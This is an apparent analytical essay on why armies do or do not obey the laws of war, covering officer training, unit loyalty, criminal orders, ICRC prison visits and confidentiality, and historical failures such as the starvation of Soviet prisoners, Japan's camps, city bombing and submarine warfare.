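An officer who gives the right answer in a survey may still behave badly in war, so Bell asked army veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan about the officers who had led them. Officers from West Point had enforced the laws of war more often than officers from the other two programmes. They also seemed to put more emphasis on values and on protecting civilians, but these differences were not statistically significant. The groups did not differ in how strictly they enforced other rules, so West Point graduates were probably not just stricter in general.

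Veterans whose leaders had said that protecting civilians was right, or was part of being an American soldier, were much more likely to report that their unit had made it a priority. This remained true after Bell accounted for the unit's discipline and morale, the enemy threat and several other conditions. However, the same veterans described both the leader and the unit, and someone who remembers his unit as decent may also remember his commander as principled, whatever either did. Bell works for the ICRC, which has a stake in showing that training works, though he reports the weak results along with the strong ones.

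Terry and McQuinn also cite Bell's earlier analysis of conflict data from Iraq and Afghanistan. Bell found that American units whose officers had received more intensive training in restraint used less violence against civilians, even after he accounted for the officers' ability as combat leaders. This evidence is more direct than veterans' memories, but the army had not assigned officers to training at random.

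The best-documented attempt to change the behaviour of soldiers already at war took place in Iraq. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, studied an American brigade of about 3,500 soldiers on a 15-month deployment there. Earlier surveys had revealed widespread misconduct towards civilians, and the commanding general ordered new training in late 2007. It took 60 to 90 minutes. Leaders at each level taught those directly below them, down to the smallest groups. They used clips from war films such as *Platoon* to start discussions about looting, killing civilians and reporting a comrade.

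Warner and colleagues compared 397 soldiers surveyed before the training with 421 surveyed about three months after it. The share who admitted to unnecessarily damaging or destroying private property fell from 13.6% to 5.0%. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a civilian rose from 36% to 59%.

These effects are probably too large for such a short training session to explain alone. The study had no comparison group of soldiers who missed the training. Violence in Iraq had also fallen since the first survey, which could have reduced misconduct, because Warner and colleagues found that the frequency and intensity of combat was its strongest predictor. According to MDedge, a medical news site, a commentary published with the study added that soldiers were constantly joining and leaving the war zone, which made the samples harder to compare, and that the results relied on what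 soldiers said about themselves. Soldiers who had just heard their commander condemn looting may have become less willing to admit to it, whether or not they looted less.

### When loyalty protects the offender

Armies build strong bonds between soldiers because those who trust each other fight better. The same bonds make them reluctant to report each other's crimes. Of 2,195 American soldiers surveyed in Iraq in 2007, only 41% said they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent civilian. Canadian surveys in Afghanistan suggest that training soldiers to intervene could be a partial remedy. Troops there were more willing to stop a comrade's mistreatment of civilians than to report it afterwards, perhaps because stopping him can also protect him from punishment.

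The Australian army supplied much of the evidence for the 2018 study. In 2020 an official inquiry found credible information that the army's special forces had unlawfully killed 39 people in Afghanistan. Some soldiers had carried spare weapons and radios to place beside the dead, so that photographs would show an armed enemy. None of the accounts the inquiry heard suggested that anyone had thought the killings were legal, so the problem was not ignorance of the law. The soldiers belonged to small, close units that worked far from senior commanders, and their loyalty to one another helped to hide the crimes for years.

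More training may even strengthen soldiers' loyalty to the military rather than their commitment to human rights. The United States teaches foreign armies to respect human rights and to obey civilian governments. Joyce (2022), in *Soldiers' Dilemma*, ran a survey experiment with Liberian soldiers on what they would do when these two principles conflicted. The soldiers put loyalty to their unit, the military and its shared goals first. This tendency was strongest among those with the most American training.

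### When the order comes from above

Discipline makes soldiers' conduct match what their leaders want, which is useful only if the leaders want restraint. Terry and McQuinn's comparison of two Colombian rebel groups shows this. The FARC was organised like an army, with strict rules, constant drill and membership for life. Its smaller rival, the ELN, gave local commanders more freedom. Both groups punished rape with death, and it seems to have been rare in both. The FARC's tight control also let it curb other violence its leaders had not approved. But the FARC committed seven times as many massacres of civilians as the ELN, more than its greater size could explain, and its leaders ordered most of its violence.

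Officers can refuse a criminal order, but an army cannot count on them to do so. In October 1941 a German battalion commander in occupied Belarus told his three company commanders to kill all the Jews in their areas. One obeyed at once. Another refused and told his superior that he would not burden his soldiers with such a task. The third hesitated until the order came in writing, then had his senior sergeant carry it out while he busied himself with paperwork. All three were subject to the same military discipline, and the one who refused was defying it.

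Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard thought criminal orders were less common than silence or tacit permission. That may be true of individual incidents, but in Morrow's data, when a side disregarded a rule completely, it was nearly always state policy. Training is therefore least effective against the most serious violations.

### What professional restraint depends on

An army needs several things before training and discipline can do much good:

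- **A working chain of command.** Leaders must be able to give an order and have it followed. During fighting in the South Sudanese town of Kodok in 2017, armed men looted everything except the hospital, where only padlocked wooden doors protected the main building. The ICRC had pressed every side to spare it, and commanders apparently wanted the population to stay. Even in a chaotic war, some commanders had more control over their fighters than they claimed.
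- **A long shared education.** A short course can change some attitudes, but the evidence from West Point suggests that people need years of immersion before they accept risks to their own side for the sake of strangers. No frontier AI developer puts its staff through anything similar.
- **A professional identity that includes the rules.** Soldiers must believe that killing a prisoner makes them worse soldiers. If their unit admires it, the desire to belong will encourage the crime.
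- **Punishment by their own institution.** Soldiers fear their own army's courts more than distant international ones, but only if the army is willing to use them. Australia's inquiry into its special forces began in 2016, and seven years passed before police charged the first soldier with a murder in Afghanistan.

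## Neutral intermediaries between enemies

A prisoner whose guards beat him can do little if their officers don't care, because his government cannot see into the camp. Since the nineteenth century, warring states have often let neutral outsiders visit camps on behalf of the prisoners' governments. By the First World War, all the main warring states relied on neutral states, called protecting powers, to look after their people in enemy hands, according to Wylie and Crossland's *The Korean War and the post-war prisoners of war (POW) regime, 1945-1956*.

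A protecting power acts for a government at war. Its diplomats visit that government's captured soldiers, report on the camps, deliver protests and help to negotiate exchanges. Switzerland did this for 35 states in the Second World War, often for both sides at once. The ICRC does some of the same work, but it acts for the prisoners rather than for their government. It also collects prisoners' names, forwards their letters and supplies food and medicine.

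*The Wehrmacht War Crimes Bureau, 1939-1945* (De Zayas, 1989) describes how Germany sent protests to its enemies through Switzerland. The German foreign ministry sent a note to its embassy in Bern, which gave it to the Swiss foreign ministry. The Swiss telegraphed it to their embassy in London or Washington, which delivered it to the British or American government. That government investigated and replied through Bern. In one case, a German private named Hans Greiss swore that in November 1944 the Americans had made him and other prisoners dig trenches under German shellfire, which killed two men and wounded twenty. Germany sent its protest on 26 January 1945, too late to help the men in the trenches, but the channel gave the accused government a way to answer an allegation before the enemy retaliated.

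### One visit, from request to follow-up

Iraq invaded Iran on 22 September 1980. The next day the ICRC wrote to both governments, reminding them of their duties under the Geneva Conventions and offering its services. According to the ICRC's annual reports, Iraq authorised a visit on 26 September, and delegates reached Baghdad two days later. They toured hospitals around Kirkuk and agreed on procedures with the authorities, then began visiting Iranian prisoners on 10 October. Iran let delegates see its Iraqi prisoners from 22 October.

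The ICRC insists on five conditions before it starts visiting prisoners. Its delegates must be able to see all the prisoners covered by the agreement, enter every part of the places that hold them, speak without witnesses to prisoners they choose, and return for further visits. The authorities must also supply a list of the prisoners or let the delegates make one.

Each condition blocks an obvious way of deceiving the visitors. A commander could otherwise hide injured men in a locked building, or choose well-fed prisoners for the interviews. Aeschlimann (2005) explains in *Protection of detainees* that delegates need to see some prisoners again to check whether guards have punished them for talking. Staiff (2000) asked in *Visits to detained torture victims by the ICRC (I)* what harm a visit might do to people who had been tortured.

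The commander begins a visit by meeting the delegates, explaining how the camp works and handing over any lists and plans. Staff then take the delegates around the cells, kitchens, toilets, clinic and punishment block. The delegates spend most of their time interviewing prisoners privately, in a place they choose because nobody can overhear. A doctor often comes too. At a closing meeting, the delegates tell the commander what they found and recommend changes. They repeat a prisoner's account only if he agrees, and the ICRC says it checks such accounts against other sources and its own observations.

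The ICRC then sends reports to the commander's superiors and returns to see whether anything has changed. It also keeps a record of each registered prisoner, so that delegates can ask where he is on the next visit. By the end of 1980, delegates had seen about 1,500 Iranian prisoners in Iraq and delivered 2,793 of the 3,023 family messages they had received there. Their doctors listed the badly wounded and seriously ill prisoners whom the conventions entitled to go home. In 1981, after months of negotiation, three airlifts between Tehran and Baghdad via Cyprus returned 62 Iraqis and 102 Iranians.

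Even regular visits could miss people. The ICRC later concluded that Iraq had hidden some Iranian prisoners since the start of the war, and knew the names of several hundred of them.

### Silence in exchange for access

Because the ICRC promises confidentiality, a government risks less embarrassment by letting it in, and officials can discuss torture without every admission becoming public. Confidentiality also helps protect the delegates and the people they visit, according to the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions*.

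The ICRC's promise of confidentiality also applies in court. The ICRC does not testify about specific violations or hand over its confidential documents, and the International Criminal Court's rules recognise its right to refuse. ICRC staff sign a pledge of discretion. As of December 2012, the organisation's archive rules kept general files closed for 40 years and files with personal information for 60 (ICRC, 2013).

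Confidentiality has limits, which ICRC's *Action by the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2005) sets out. If private talks with the violator do not work, the organisation can go further:

1. It can share its concerns in confidence with governments or others who have influence over the violator.
2. It can say publicly that the private talks are going badly, without giving details of the abuses.
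3. It can publicly condemn specific violations.

The ICRC publicly condemns violations only if they are major and have been repeated or are likely to be. Its delegates must also have seen the violations or have reliable and verifiable evidence of them, private efforts must have failed, and publicity must be in the victims' interest. The ICRC can also suspend its visits if a government breaks the agreed procedure or ignores its findings.

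The governments that receive the reports must keep them confidential too. Otherwise a government could publish the praise and leave out the criticism. After the Iranian revolution, the new authorities published extracts from a report on visits to the Shah's prisons in 1977. In January 1980 the ICRC responded by publishing all its reports on those visits, and it stated a general rule that if a government publishes an incomplete version of a report, the ICRC may publish the whole.

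### How visitors support reciprocity

A visitor whom both sides trust reduces the noise that makes reciprocity unstable. In the earlier repeated-game example, a 5% chance of a false alarm in each round left only a 36% chance of twenty rounds without one. If visits cut the risk to 1% per round, that chance would rise to 82%.

Visits also make some violations harder to hide. Once the ICRC has registered a prisoner and told his family, his captors cannot easily deny that they hold him, and will have to explain if he disappears.

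Although the ICRC's reports are confidential, it has often sent them to the prisoners' own side as well as to their captors, which lets that side react. It did so with its reports on prisoners in Israel and the occupied territories, for example, and Iraq received the ICRC's findings on Iranian camps. A government that gets no report still learns something from the lists of names and from the letters, which censors read.

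The visitors, however, usually meet men who have already reached a camp, and many killings of prisoners happen within minutes of surrender. A government can therefore receive accurate reports that the enemy's camps are decent while its front-line troops take few prisoners alive.

### What the visits achieved in the Second World War

ICRC delegates made more than 11,000 visits to camps during the Second World War, and the diplomats of protecting powers made many others, but they reached only a minority of prisoners. Wylie and Crossland estimate that some 70% of prisoners had no protection from any outside party. They also cite a rough estimate by the ICRC lawyer Jean Pictet that about four million prisoners, or one in three, were protected.

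Germany usually let neutrals visit British and American prisoners. Wylie and Crossland argue that even the Nazi government sometimes moderated its conduct because it cared what would be in the inspection reports. Until December 1941 the United States represented British interests in Berlin, and Germany replied satisfactorily to most of the protests American diplomats delivered. The Swiss then took over, representing both sides. They helped prevent several crises over prisoners and also carried messages in the dispute over shackling. In 1944 the Gestapo murdered fifty Allied airmen who had escaped from the camp at Sagan. Wylie and Crossland think such killings of Western prisoners remained exceptional largely because of the Swiss and the ICRC.

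This judgement is plausible, but historians cannot easily separate the effect of the visits from that of reciprocity. Britain and the United States held many Germans, and all three countries had ratified the same convention. The Nazis also treated Western Europeans very differently from Slavs for ideological reasons. The great majority of the 1.8 million French prisoners in Germany survived, although Berlin had replaced their protecting power with Georges Scapini, an envoy of the collaborationist Vichy government. But ICRC delegates continued to visit them, so their case does not cleanly show what happens without neutrals. The most cautious reading is that visits strengthened reciprocity where Germany already had reasons to show restraint.

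Germany ended neutral protection where it did not want it. It turned away Swedish diplomats who tried to help Polish prisoners, arguing that Poland no longer existed. After Germany invaded in 1941, the Soviet Union tried and failed to have Sweden protect its prisoners, and the ICRC never gained an effective role between the two armies. Moscow later refused to accept Switzerland as neutral because of Swiss dealings with Germany.

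Japan restricted the visitors' travel and usually denied outside help to prisoners who were not Westerners. It never recognised the ICRC's delegate in Borneo, a Swiss doctor named Matthaeus Vischer. The Japanese navy treated his attempts to learn prisoners' names and send them food as part of a conspiracy, and executed him and his wife in December 1943.

### The ICRC and the Nazi camps

The 1929 convention protected prisoners of war but gave the ICRC no right to visit civilians whom a state had imprisoned. By the autumn of 1942 the ICRC's leaders had credible reports that Germany was murdering Europe's Jews. On 14 October its governing committee discussed a draft public appeal about the treatment of civilians, which did not mention Jews by name. Most members had favoured an appeal, but the committee dropped the idea after two members opposed it: Philipp Etter, who also served in the Swiss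 government, and Carl Burckhardt, one of the committee's most influential members.

The opponents thought an appeal would achieve nothing and might endanger the ICRC's work for prisoners of war. The Swiss government had its own reasons to avoid provoking Germany. The ICRC could help British and French soldiers only with German permission. The decision shows that this gave Germany influence even over what the ICRC said about people it was not allowed to help.

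In June 1944 Germany let an ICRC delegate, Maurice Rossel, into Theresienstadt, a ghetto and transit camp in occupied Bohemia. The SS had deported some 7,500 people to Auschwitz the month before to make the place look less crowded. It had also repainted buildings and rehearsed the inmates. SS officers escorted Rossel throughout and did not let him speak to any Jews in private. He wrote a favourable report. That autumn the SS deported another 18,000 people to Auschwitz.

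Rossel's visit to Theresienstadt helped the Nazis more than no visit would have. The convention on prisoners of war then in force required private interviews only as a general rule, and it did not cover Theresienstadt. The 1949 conventions required them for both prisoners of war and civilian internees, a change Aeschlimann attributes partly to Rossel's visit.

The organisation took decades to acknowledge its failure. It gave the historian Jean-Claude Favez access to its archives, and in a 1988 book he concluded that it should have spoken out. In 2015 Peter Maurer, then its president, said that the ICRC had failed as a humanitarian organisation because it had lost its moral compass. Nobody knows whether an appeal in 1942 would have saved anyone, but it might have warned some people who still thought that deportation meant forced labour. By the ICRC's present standards, the crimes were grave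 enough to justify speaking out even if that was unlikely to change German policy.

### Korea and the retreat from supervision

Governments wanted stronger supervision after the war. In the 1949 convention on prisoners, 34 of the 143 articles gave duties to protecting powers. If there was no protecting power, the captor had to ask another neutral state or an impartial organisation to take its place. If that failed, the captor had to accept help from a humanitarian body such as the ICRC. The ICRC nearly lost its supervisory role in 1948, when the American delegation to a Red Cross conference proposed leaving it out of the draft, partly because the Soviet Union was so hostile to it. The ICRC kept the role by ten votes to eight. The Soviet Union then attached a reservation that it would not recognise a substitute unless the prisoners' own government had agreed to it.

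The Korean War began in June 1950, before the new conventions were in force, though both sides promised to respect their humanitarian principles. By the end of 1951 the ICRC had sent 200 communications to North Korea and received two replies. Its president travelled to Beijing without success. The ICRC gave China and North Korea the names of captured communist soldiers, hoping to receive names in return, but this failed too. North Korea instead let in sympathetic "peace movements". Some families in the West learned from staged radio broadcasts that a relative was alive. About 2,700 of the 7,100 Americans captured in the war died in captivity.

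The ICRC continued to visit the UN forces' prison camps in the south even though the north let it see nobody, so direct reciprocity does not explain the UN side's cooperation. Wylie and Crossland argue that refusing the ICRC would have damaged the UN side's reputation, made communist accusations of germ warfare more believable, and ended any hope of getting aid to its own captured soldiers.

The UN command did not want much scrutiny either. It committed only to the convention on prisoners because it worried about what the ICRC's delegates "might discover and report" under the others, particularly about South Korean troops' treatment of civilians. It also tried to see the delegates' camp reports before they went to UN headquarters. Neither side had appointed a protecting power at the start of the war. Western governments feared that appointing one would recognize North Korea as a state, and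 the only foreign embassies in its capital belonged to communist countries.

Wylie and Crossland think Western governments concluded that they were better off without protecting powers, which would have looked into their own conduct as well as the enemy's. The ICRC adapted by stressing relief over judgement, writing in a 1951 note on alleged violations that "instead of passing judgement, the Red Cross must bring help". Wylie and Crossland accept that this was probably wise in the Cold War, but say it left the conventions "largely under-supervised".

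### Prisoners in the war between Russia and Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine are both bound by the 1949 conventions, so ICRC delegates have a legal right to see every prisoner of war on both sides. In July 2022 an explosion killed more than fifty Ukrainian prisoners at Olenivka, in Russian-held territory, and each side blamed the other. Neutral visitors exist to reduce this kind of uncertainty, but the ICRC was still waiting to get in that October, when it said it could not enter a prison by force, according to The Kyiv Independent. The UN appointed a fact-finding mission but disbanded it in January 2023 before it had visited the site.

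The ICRC had some access to prisoners in Russia early in the war. Its last visit there was in 2024, according to The Straits Times' *Red Cross says no access to prisoners of war in Russia* (2026). By the end of August 2026 it had visited more than 9,800 prisoners on both sides, mainly in Ukraine. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, went to Russia in early July 2026, and the prisoners were a main subject of her talks, according to ICRC's *Russia* (2026). In September the ICRC confirmed that it still had no access to prisoners in Russia. Reuters' *Red Cross says no access to Ukrainian POWs in two years* (2026) adds that UN investigators have gathered evidence of systematic torture in Russian detention centres, which Russia denies.

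A prisoner whose captor never confirms holding him is in an even worse position. About 1,500 Ukrainians whom Russia had not confirmed holding faced prosecution there in October 2026, according to *Russia has kept the Red Cross away from Ukrainian POWs since 2024* (Stanovych, 2026). A soldier's wife quoted in the article said that Russia moved captives whenever their families found them. The ICRC encourages the families of confirmed prisoners to write letters, which it hands to the detaining authorities, but these cannot replace a private conversation with the prisoner.

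Ukraine has continued to admit the ICRC, much as the UN forces did in Korea. UN monitors found that Ukrainian forces had also abused Russian prisoners, but mostly soon after capture or on the way to a camp, and much less once the prisoners reached the official camps. Outside visits, Ukraine's dependence on Western support, and its wish to encourage Russian soldiers to surrender may each have contributed to the better treatment in the camps.

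Meanwhile the two countries have exchanged thousands of prisoners. Neither side has to let anyone into its prisons for an exchange, because each can count the people who come home. Returning prisoners also bring evidence of how their captors treated them, though too late to protect them.

### Does confidentiality protect the violators?

Critics argue that confidentiality lets a government benefit from the good reputation that ICRC visits bring while the abuse continues. The events at Abu Ghraib support this argument. In October 2003, ICRC delegates saw American guards there keeping prisoners naked in dark cells. The delegates complained at once, and in February 2004 the ICRC gave the coalition authorities a report on its visits to prisons in Iraq. But guards took many of the worst photographs after the October visit, and public pressure began only when CBS broadcast them in April 2004. The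 Wall Street Journal published extracts from the leaked report about a week later. If the ICRC had published what it knew in October, some of the prisoners might have escaped the abuse.

The ICRC replies that its delegates would never have entered the prison without confidentiality. Its access to Guantánamo Bay supports this claim. The United States let the ICRC interview detainees there in private but refused to let UN human rights experts do the same. The experts, who would have published their findings, cancelled their visit in 2005. Aeschlimann, who headed the ICRC's protection division, adds that prisoners generally worry more about being abandoned than about making their situation public. Delegates expelled after one damning report could no longer trace missing people or deliver medicine.

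The Iran–Iraq War is a rare test of what happens when the ICRC publicly accuses warring states. In May 1983 it appealed to all the states that had joined the Geneva Conventions and accused both countries of grave violations, including the summary execution of captured soldiers. MERIP's *Excerpts from International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) press release* (1984) shows that by then it had lost access to most of the 45,000 to 50,000 Iraqis whom Iran said it held, so it had little access left to lose there by going public. Delegates were visiting Iranian camps again in 1984, but the visits stopped for two years after prisoners died in a disturbance at the Gorgan camp that October. The appeal evidently did not end the visits permanently, but it did not secure reliable access either.

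After the deaths at the Gorgan camp, Iran and Iraq agreed to admit a UN mission that would report publicly. According to the United Nations, Iraq's condition was that the mission start its work in Iran at Gorgan. Each government wanted the other's prisons inspected more than it disliked publicity about its own.

Leaks are another source of evidence because the ICRC does not choose when they happen. After Le Monde published the ICRC's findings on French detention camps in Algeria in January 1960, the organization's next mission there did not take place for about a year. But its visits to American prisons in Iraq and at Guantánamo continued after the leaks of 2004. Governments may punish the ICRC less for a leak than for a deliberate denunciation, so these cases probably understate the risk of speaking out.

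The Council of Europe's anti-torture committee also visits prisons. It can enter any place of detention in the Council's member states and interview prisoners privately. Its reports are confidential unless the government concerned agrees to publish them, and most governments now agree. This shows that a body can keep its access to prisons even when its findings are published, but these states accepted the visits by treaty, mostly in peacetime, and their neighbours expect them to cooperate. A government fighting for its survival has more to hide and may care less about what its neighbours think.

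The ICRC's promise of confidentiality probably persuades some governments to admit its visitors, particularly governments that care about their reputation. It did not persuade North Korea, and it has not kept Russia's prisons open to the ICRC since 2024. Once a government has refused all access for a long time, the ICRC has much less to lose by saying so publicly, although it may still hope to resume visits or have other work in the country to protect.

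Better evidence would have to show how prisoners were treated. Researchers could compare prisoners' accounts of beatings, food and deaths before and after the first visit to each camp, and compare camps that delegates reached early with similar ones they reached late. They could also track delegates' access and prisoners' treatment after every leak or public condemnation, including cases where a government made threats but did not carry them out. The ICRC's files record what its delegates asked for and whether they got it. As more of those files open, historians can check how often a private complaint stopped an abuse and how often the ICRC kept quiet while abuse continued.

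## Wars in which all four mechanisms failed

In the autumn of 1941, neutral diplomats were inspecting German camps for British prisoners while the same German army starved Soviet prisoners to death by the hundreds of thousands. Reciprocity, reputation, discipline and neutral visitors all gave the British at least some protection, but gave the Soviets almost none. The mechanisms failed in other ways in Japan's prison camps, the bombing of cities, submarine warfare and Iraq's gas attacks, and in some of these cases one mechanism still had a small effect after the others had failed.

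### Soviet prisoners in German hands

Germany captured 3.35 million Soviet soldiers in the first six months of its invasion. About 2 million of them died within months, according to *Soviet prisoners of war* by nsdoku, a Munich documentation centre on the Nazi period. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Nazi Persecution of Soviet Prisoners of War* reports that Germany took some 5.7 million Soviet prisoners over the whole war and that about 3.3 million (57%) died, compared with about 8,300 (3.6%) of 231,000 British and American prisoners. Soviet prisoners were therefore roughly sixteen times as likely to die as British and American ones.

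German officials excused this by pointing out that the Soviet Union had not joined the 1929 convention on prisoners. Admiral Wilhelm Canaris, the head of German military intelligence, objected in a memorandum on 15 September 1941. He wrote that the convention did not apply but general international law did, and that under that law captivity was "neither revenge nor punishment". Wilhelm Keitel, the chief of the armed forces high command, noted on the memorandum that such objections came from a chivalrous idea of war. "This is the destruction of an ideology", he wrote, and approved the measures. The Nuremberg tribunal quoted this exchange in its judgment, which the history website PHDN reproduces, and found the legal excuse "quite without foundation".

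Keitel's note is strong evidence that Soviet ratification would not have saved most of these men, though the Polish case makes this a little less certain. Poland had ratified the convention, and although German troops murdered many Polish prisoners during the invasion of 1939, most Polish officers who reached the camps survived the war. Nazi leaders despised Poles too, and Poland no longer had an army that could retaliate, so the treaty may have helped protect these officers. But Germany was not trying to starve them to death.

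Moscow did try to set up some reciprocity. In June 1941 its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, accepted a Red Cross offer to exchange information about prisoners if the other side did the same, according to Project Runeberg's *Instead of arms*, a memoir by the Swedish Red Cross leader Folke Bernadotte. But the Soviet government would not go much further. The American State Department wanted it to join the convention, or at least declare that it would apply the rules reciprocally. The American ambassador reported that autumn, in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Steinhardt) to the Secretary of State*, that Soviet officials thought this unnecessary because they already treated German prisoners far better than Germany treated theirs. They also resented Switzerland, which had never recognised their government, and refused to let even friendly foreign officers observe their operations.

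A Soviet threat would have done little to deter Germany in 1941 anyway, because Germany held millions of prisoners, the Soviet Union held few, and Hitler expected to win within months. Foreign opinion had little effect either. When Molotov protested to all the non-Axis powers in November, a German communiqué dismissed his note with "profound contempt", as the Gisborne Herald's *Nazi "Contempt"* (1941) reported from London.

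Discipline still worked in the German army, but it served the policy of killing. Before the invasion, Hitler's command told troops to shoot captured Soviet political officers and largely freed soldiers from prosecution for crimes against Soviet civilians. The same chain of command passed on orders to feed British prisoners and orders that left Soviet prisoners in open fields, where they dug holes for shelter. Germany later kept more of them alive because it needed workers, though nsdoku estimates that forced labour killed over a million.

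### Japan's promise to apply the 1929 convention

On 29 January 1942 Japan told the American and British governments that it would apply the 1929 convention *mutatis mutandis* ("with the necessary changes"). Japan took 132,134 American and British prisoners, and 35,756 of them (27%) died, according to IMTFE's *Conventional War Crimes (Atrocities)*, a chapter of the judgment of the Allied tribunal that tried Japan's leaders in Tokyo.

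Japan's army and navy had blocked ratification of the convention in 1934. They argued that all the obligations would fall on Japan, since no Japanese soldier would ever surrender. Reciprocity has little effect on a government that regards its own captured soldiers as disgraced, because it has little concern for how the enemy treats them.

The government did care about Japanese civilians abroad. Shigenori Togo, the foreign minister, wanted to give the Allies a favourable answer because several hundred thousand Japanese were living in enemy countries. The army ministry agreed. Its vice-minister wrote that Japan could hardly announce that it would observe a treaty the emperor had not ratified, but that "it would be safe to notify the world" that Japan had no objection to acting in accordance with it. The tribunal found that ministers then sent the camps no new orders to carry out this promise,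 and concluded that they had used it to obtain good treatment for Japanese in Allied hands.

Togo testified that he had meant to apply the convention as far as circumstances allowed. The judges came from the victorious countries and had reason to read the promise strictly, but none of the defendants argued that "necessary changes" covered starvation and murder. The Allies might also have been warier. During its war in China, Japan had assured an ICRC delegate that it would follow the same convention, then claimed that the treaty did not apply to the Far East.

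Switzerland, as the protecting power, began asking for access to the camps in February 1942. In July Togo refused all visits in the Philippines, Hong Kong, Malaya and the Dutch East Indies, where Japan had captured most of its prisoners. By March 1944 the Swiss minister had sent 134 notes and received 24 replies, most of them refusals or referrals to another authority. Even in May 1945 the British war secretary could report to Parliament only visits to one camp and one hospital in the previous four months (Hansard, 1945).

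The few visits that Japan allowed did little good. Japanese officers prepared the camps beforehand, and a guard sat in on every interview. After a visit to the Motoyama camp in 1943, guards made the senior prisoner kneel for five hours because he had complained about working conditions. At another camp, according to a trial transcript held by the University of Hawaii (1948), an officer told a Red Cross visitor in June 1944 that the work was beyond the men's strength. The camp then tightened discipline and cut the rations.

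Written protests also failed. In 1942 Britain complained about a photograph in a Tokyo newspaper that showed captured British soldiers sweeping the streets of Rangoon. Japan's foreign ministry replied that nothing of the kind had happened. In October 1944 it told Britain that prisoners working in Burma and Thailand had monthly medical examinations. By then the Allies had rescued survivors of the *Rakuyo Maru*, a Japanese prison ship that a submarine had sunk that September, and these men described the thousands of deaths on the Burma railway. The Allies learned the details by accident, about two years after work on the railway began.

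As defeat approached, Japan's army ministry ordered its headquarters to burn confidential papers. Japan did not agree to let neutral teams into the seven main camps until August 1945, and the news reached London a week after the surrender, according to Hansard.

Japan had treated its Russian prisoners fairly humanely in the war of 1904–05, so Japanese culture alone cannot explain this record. By the 1930s, the army's training had changed. The tribunal blamed years of instruction that surrender was shameful, which succeeded in teaching soldiers to despise anyone who gave himself up.

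### Which captors abuse their prisoners

Geoffrey Wallace, a political scientist, thinks the usual explanations of prisoner abuse give too much weight to retaliation, treaties and racial hatred. In *Welcome Guests, or Inescapable Victims?* he studied 79 wars between states from 1898 to 2003. He rated each captor's abuse as low, medium or high, based on the captor's worst score in six areas: executions, torture, denial of legal rights, forced military service, hard labour, and food and housing. He left out states that took no prisoners and so had no chance to mistreat any.

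States that wanted to annex enemy territory were about three times as likely as other states to commit the worst level of abuse of prisoners. Captured soldiers are young, trained and capable of leading a revolt, so a conqueror has a reason to kill them. This was part of the reason the Soviet Union shot more than 20,000 Polish prisoners, many of them officers, in 1940. Wars of attrition, in which each side tries to wear the other down, doubled the risk. Food and labour run short, and a desperate government may also hope that cruelty will break the enemy's will. Democracies were less than half as likely as other states to commit the worst abuse, though about a quarter of them still treated prisoners brutally.

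Germany in the east and Japan in the Pacific fit this pattern well, since both were dictatorships seizing land. But the same study also found a good deal of support for reciprocity. A captor was more than twice as likely to commit the worst abuse when its enemy did so as when its enemy's abuse was at the medium level. Abuse also fell when both sides held prisoners, by an amount comparable to the effect of democracy, although this result narrowly missed even a lenient test of statistical significance. The effect of joint ratification passed that lenient test but not the usual one.

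Wallace's explanation of the democracies' record also relies on retaliation. He argues that elected leaders worry more about what the enemy will do to their soldiers, because voters can punish them for it. He told Rutgers Today that tolerance and respect for rights explain little of the record. On this account, war aims and regime type largely determine whether a government cares about the threat of retaliation at all, so Wallace's research conflicts less with the reciprocity account than it first appears to.

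The scores involve a lot of judgement, and researchers who coded the same wars independently agreed only about 70% of the time. Wallace found the worst abuse 44% more likely in wars after 1949 than before. He does not blame the Geneva Conventions for this, since much else changed after 1949, but the finding does not support the idea that war has become more humane.

### Cities and merchant ships

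Germany could starve Soviet prisoners in 1941 with little fear of retaliation in kind. Reciprocity also failed to prevent the bombing of cities, even though Britain and Germany could each retaliate. When the war began in 1939, President Roosevelt asked every government at war to promise not to bomb civilians or undefended cities as long as its enemies also refrained. Britain, France and Germany agreed, though German aircraft were already attacking Polish towns.

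The promise lasted longer in the west. On 14 May 1940 German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam, and the next day the British cabinet allowed raids on industrial targets in the Ruhr. On 24 August German aircraft bombed central London, apparently by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin the following night, and in September Germany began the Blitz, which killed more than 40,000 British civilians. After the raid on Coventry that November, Britain targeted the centre of Mannheim in retaliation. Germany later called the flying bombs and rockets it fired at London V-weapons, after the German word for retaliation.

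Both governments presented their raids as answers to the other's, but retaliation wasn't the only motive. The Royal Air Force already believed that bombing could win the war, and each German raid gave it a justification for bombing it already wanted to do. Accuracy was also poor. A British study in 1941 found that only a third of the crews who believed they had attacked their target had come within five miles of it, and at night a city was about the smallest target a bomber could reliably hit. The rule was also vague, since factories and railway yards stand in cities. Neither side could tell whether the other had missed its target or changed its policy. By 1945, when American aircraft were burning Japanese cities, Japan had almost no means of retaliating.

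The rule on submarines was much clearer. Under a protocol Germany accepted in 1936, a submarine could not sink a merchant ship before putting the people on board in a safe place, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted. But a submarine had to surface to follow this rule, and it was easy to hit there, so even one gun on a merchant ship made compliance dangerous.

The Nuremberg judgment on Karl Dönitz, who commanded the German submarines, traces how the rule fell apart. The text on PHDN gives these steps:

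- Britain armed its merchant ships soon after the war began and told them to report any submarine they saw by radio.
- On 21 September 1939 Germany allowed attacks on all ships sailing without lights in the English Channel.
- On 1 October Britain announced that it had ordered merchant ships to ram submarines if they could.
- On 17 October Dönitz ordered his crews to attack all enemy merchant ships without warning.
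- By 18 January 1940 Germany had extended this to nearly all ships, including neutral ones, in waters near enemy coasts where it could pretend that a mine had sunk them.

The January order made exceptions for American, Italian, Japanese and Soviet ships. So Germany was still careful with countries whose hostility it feared or whose friendship it wanted, and the harm fell on sailors from smaller neutral states.

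The tribunal would not convict Dönitz for attacking armed British ships, but it found that sinking neutral ships without warning and ordering crews not to rescue survivors broke the protocol. According to the text on PHDN, it did not punish him for these breaches, partly because the American admiral Chester Nimitz had stated that the United States fought an unrestricted submarine war against Japan from its first day in the war. By then few defended the rule, because all the main naval powers had broken it.

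### Iraq's gas attacks on Iran

Iraq and Iran had both joined the 1925 ban on poison gas. In 1983, Iraq was on the defensive against a country with about three times its population, and it began using mustard gas on a large scale. It soon added nerve agents. Gas could break up Iranian infantry attacks that Iraq struggled to stop by other means. Iran had no comparable stockpile, and its revolution had left it with few allies to supply one.

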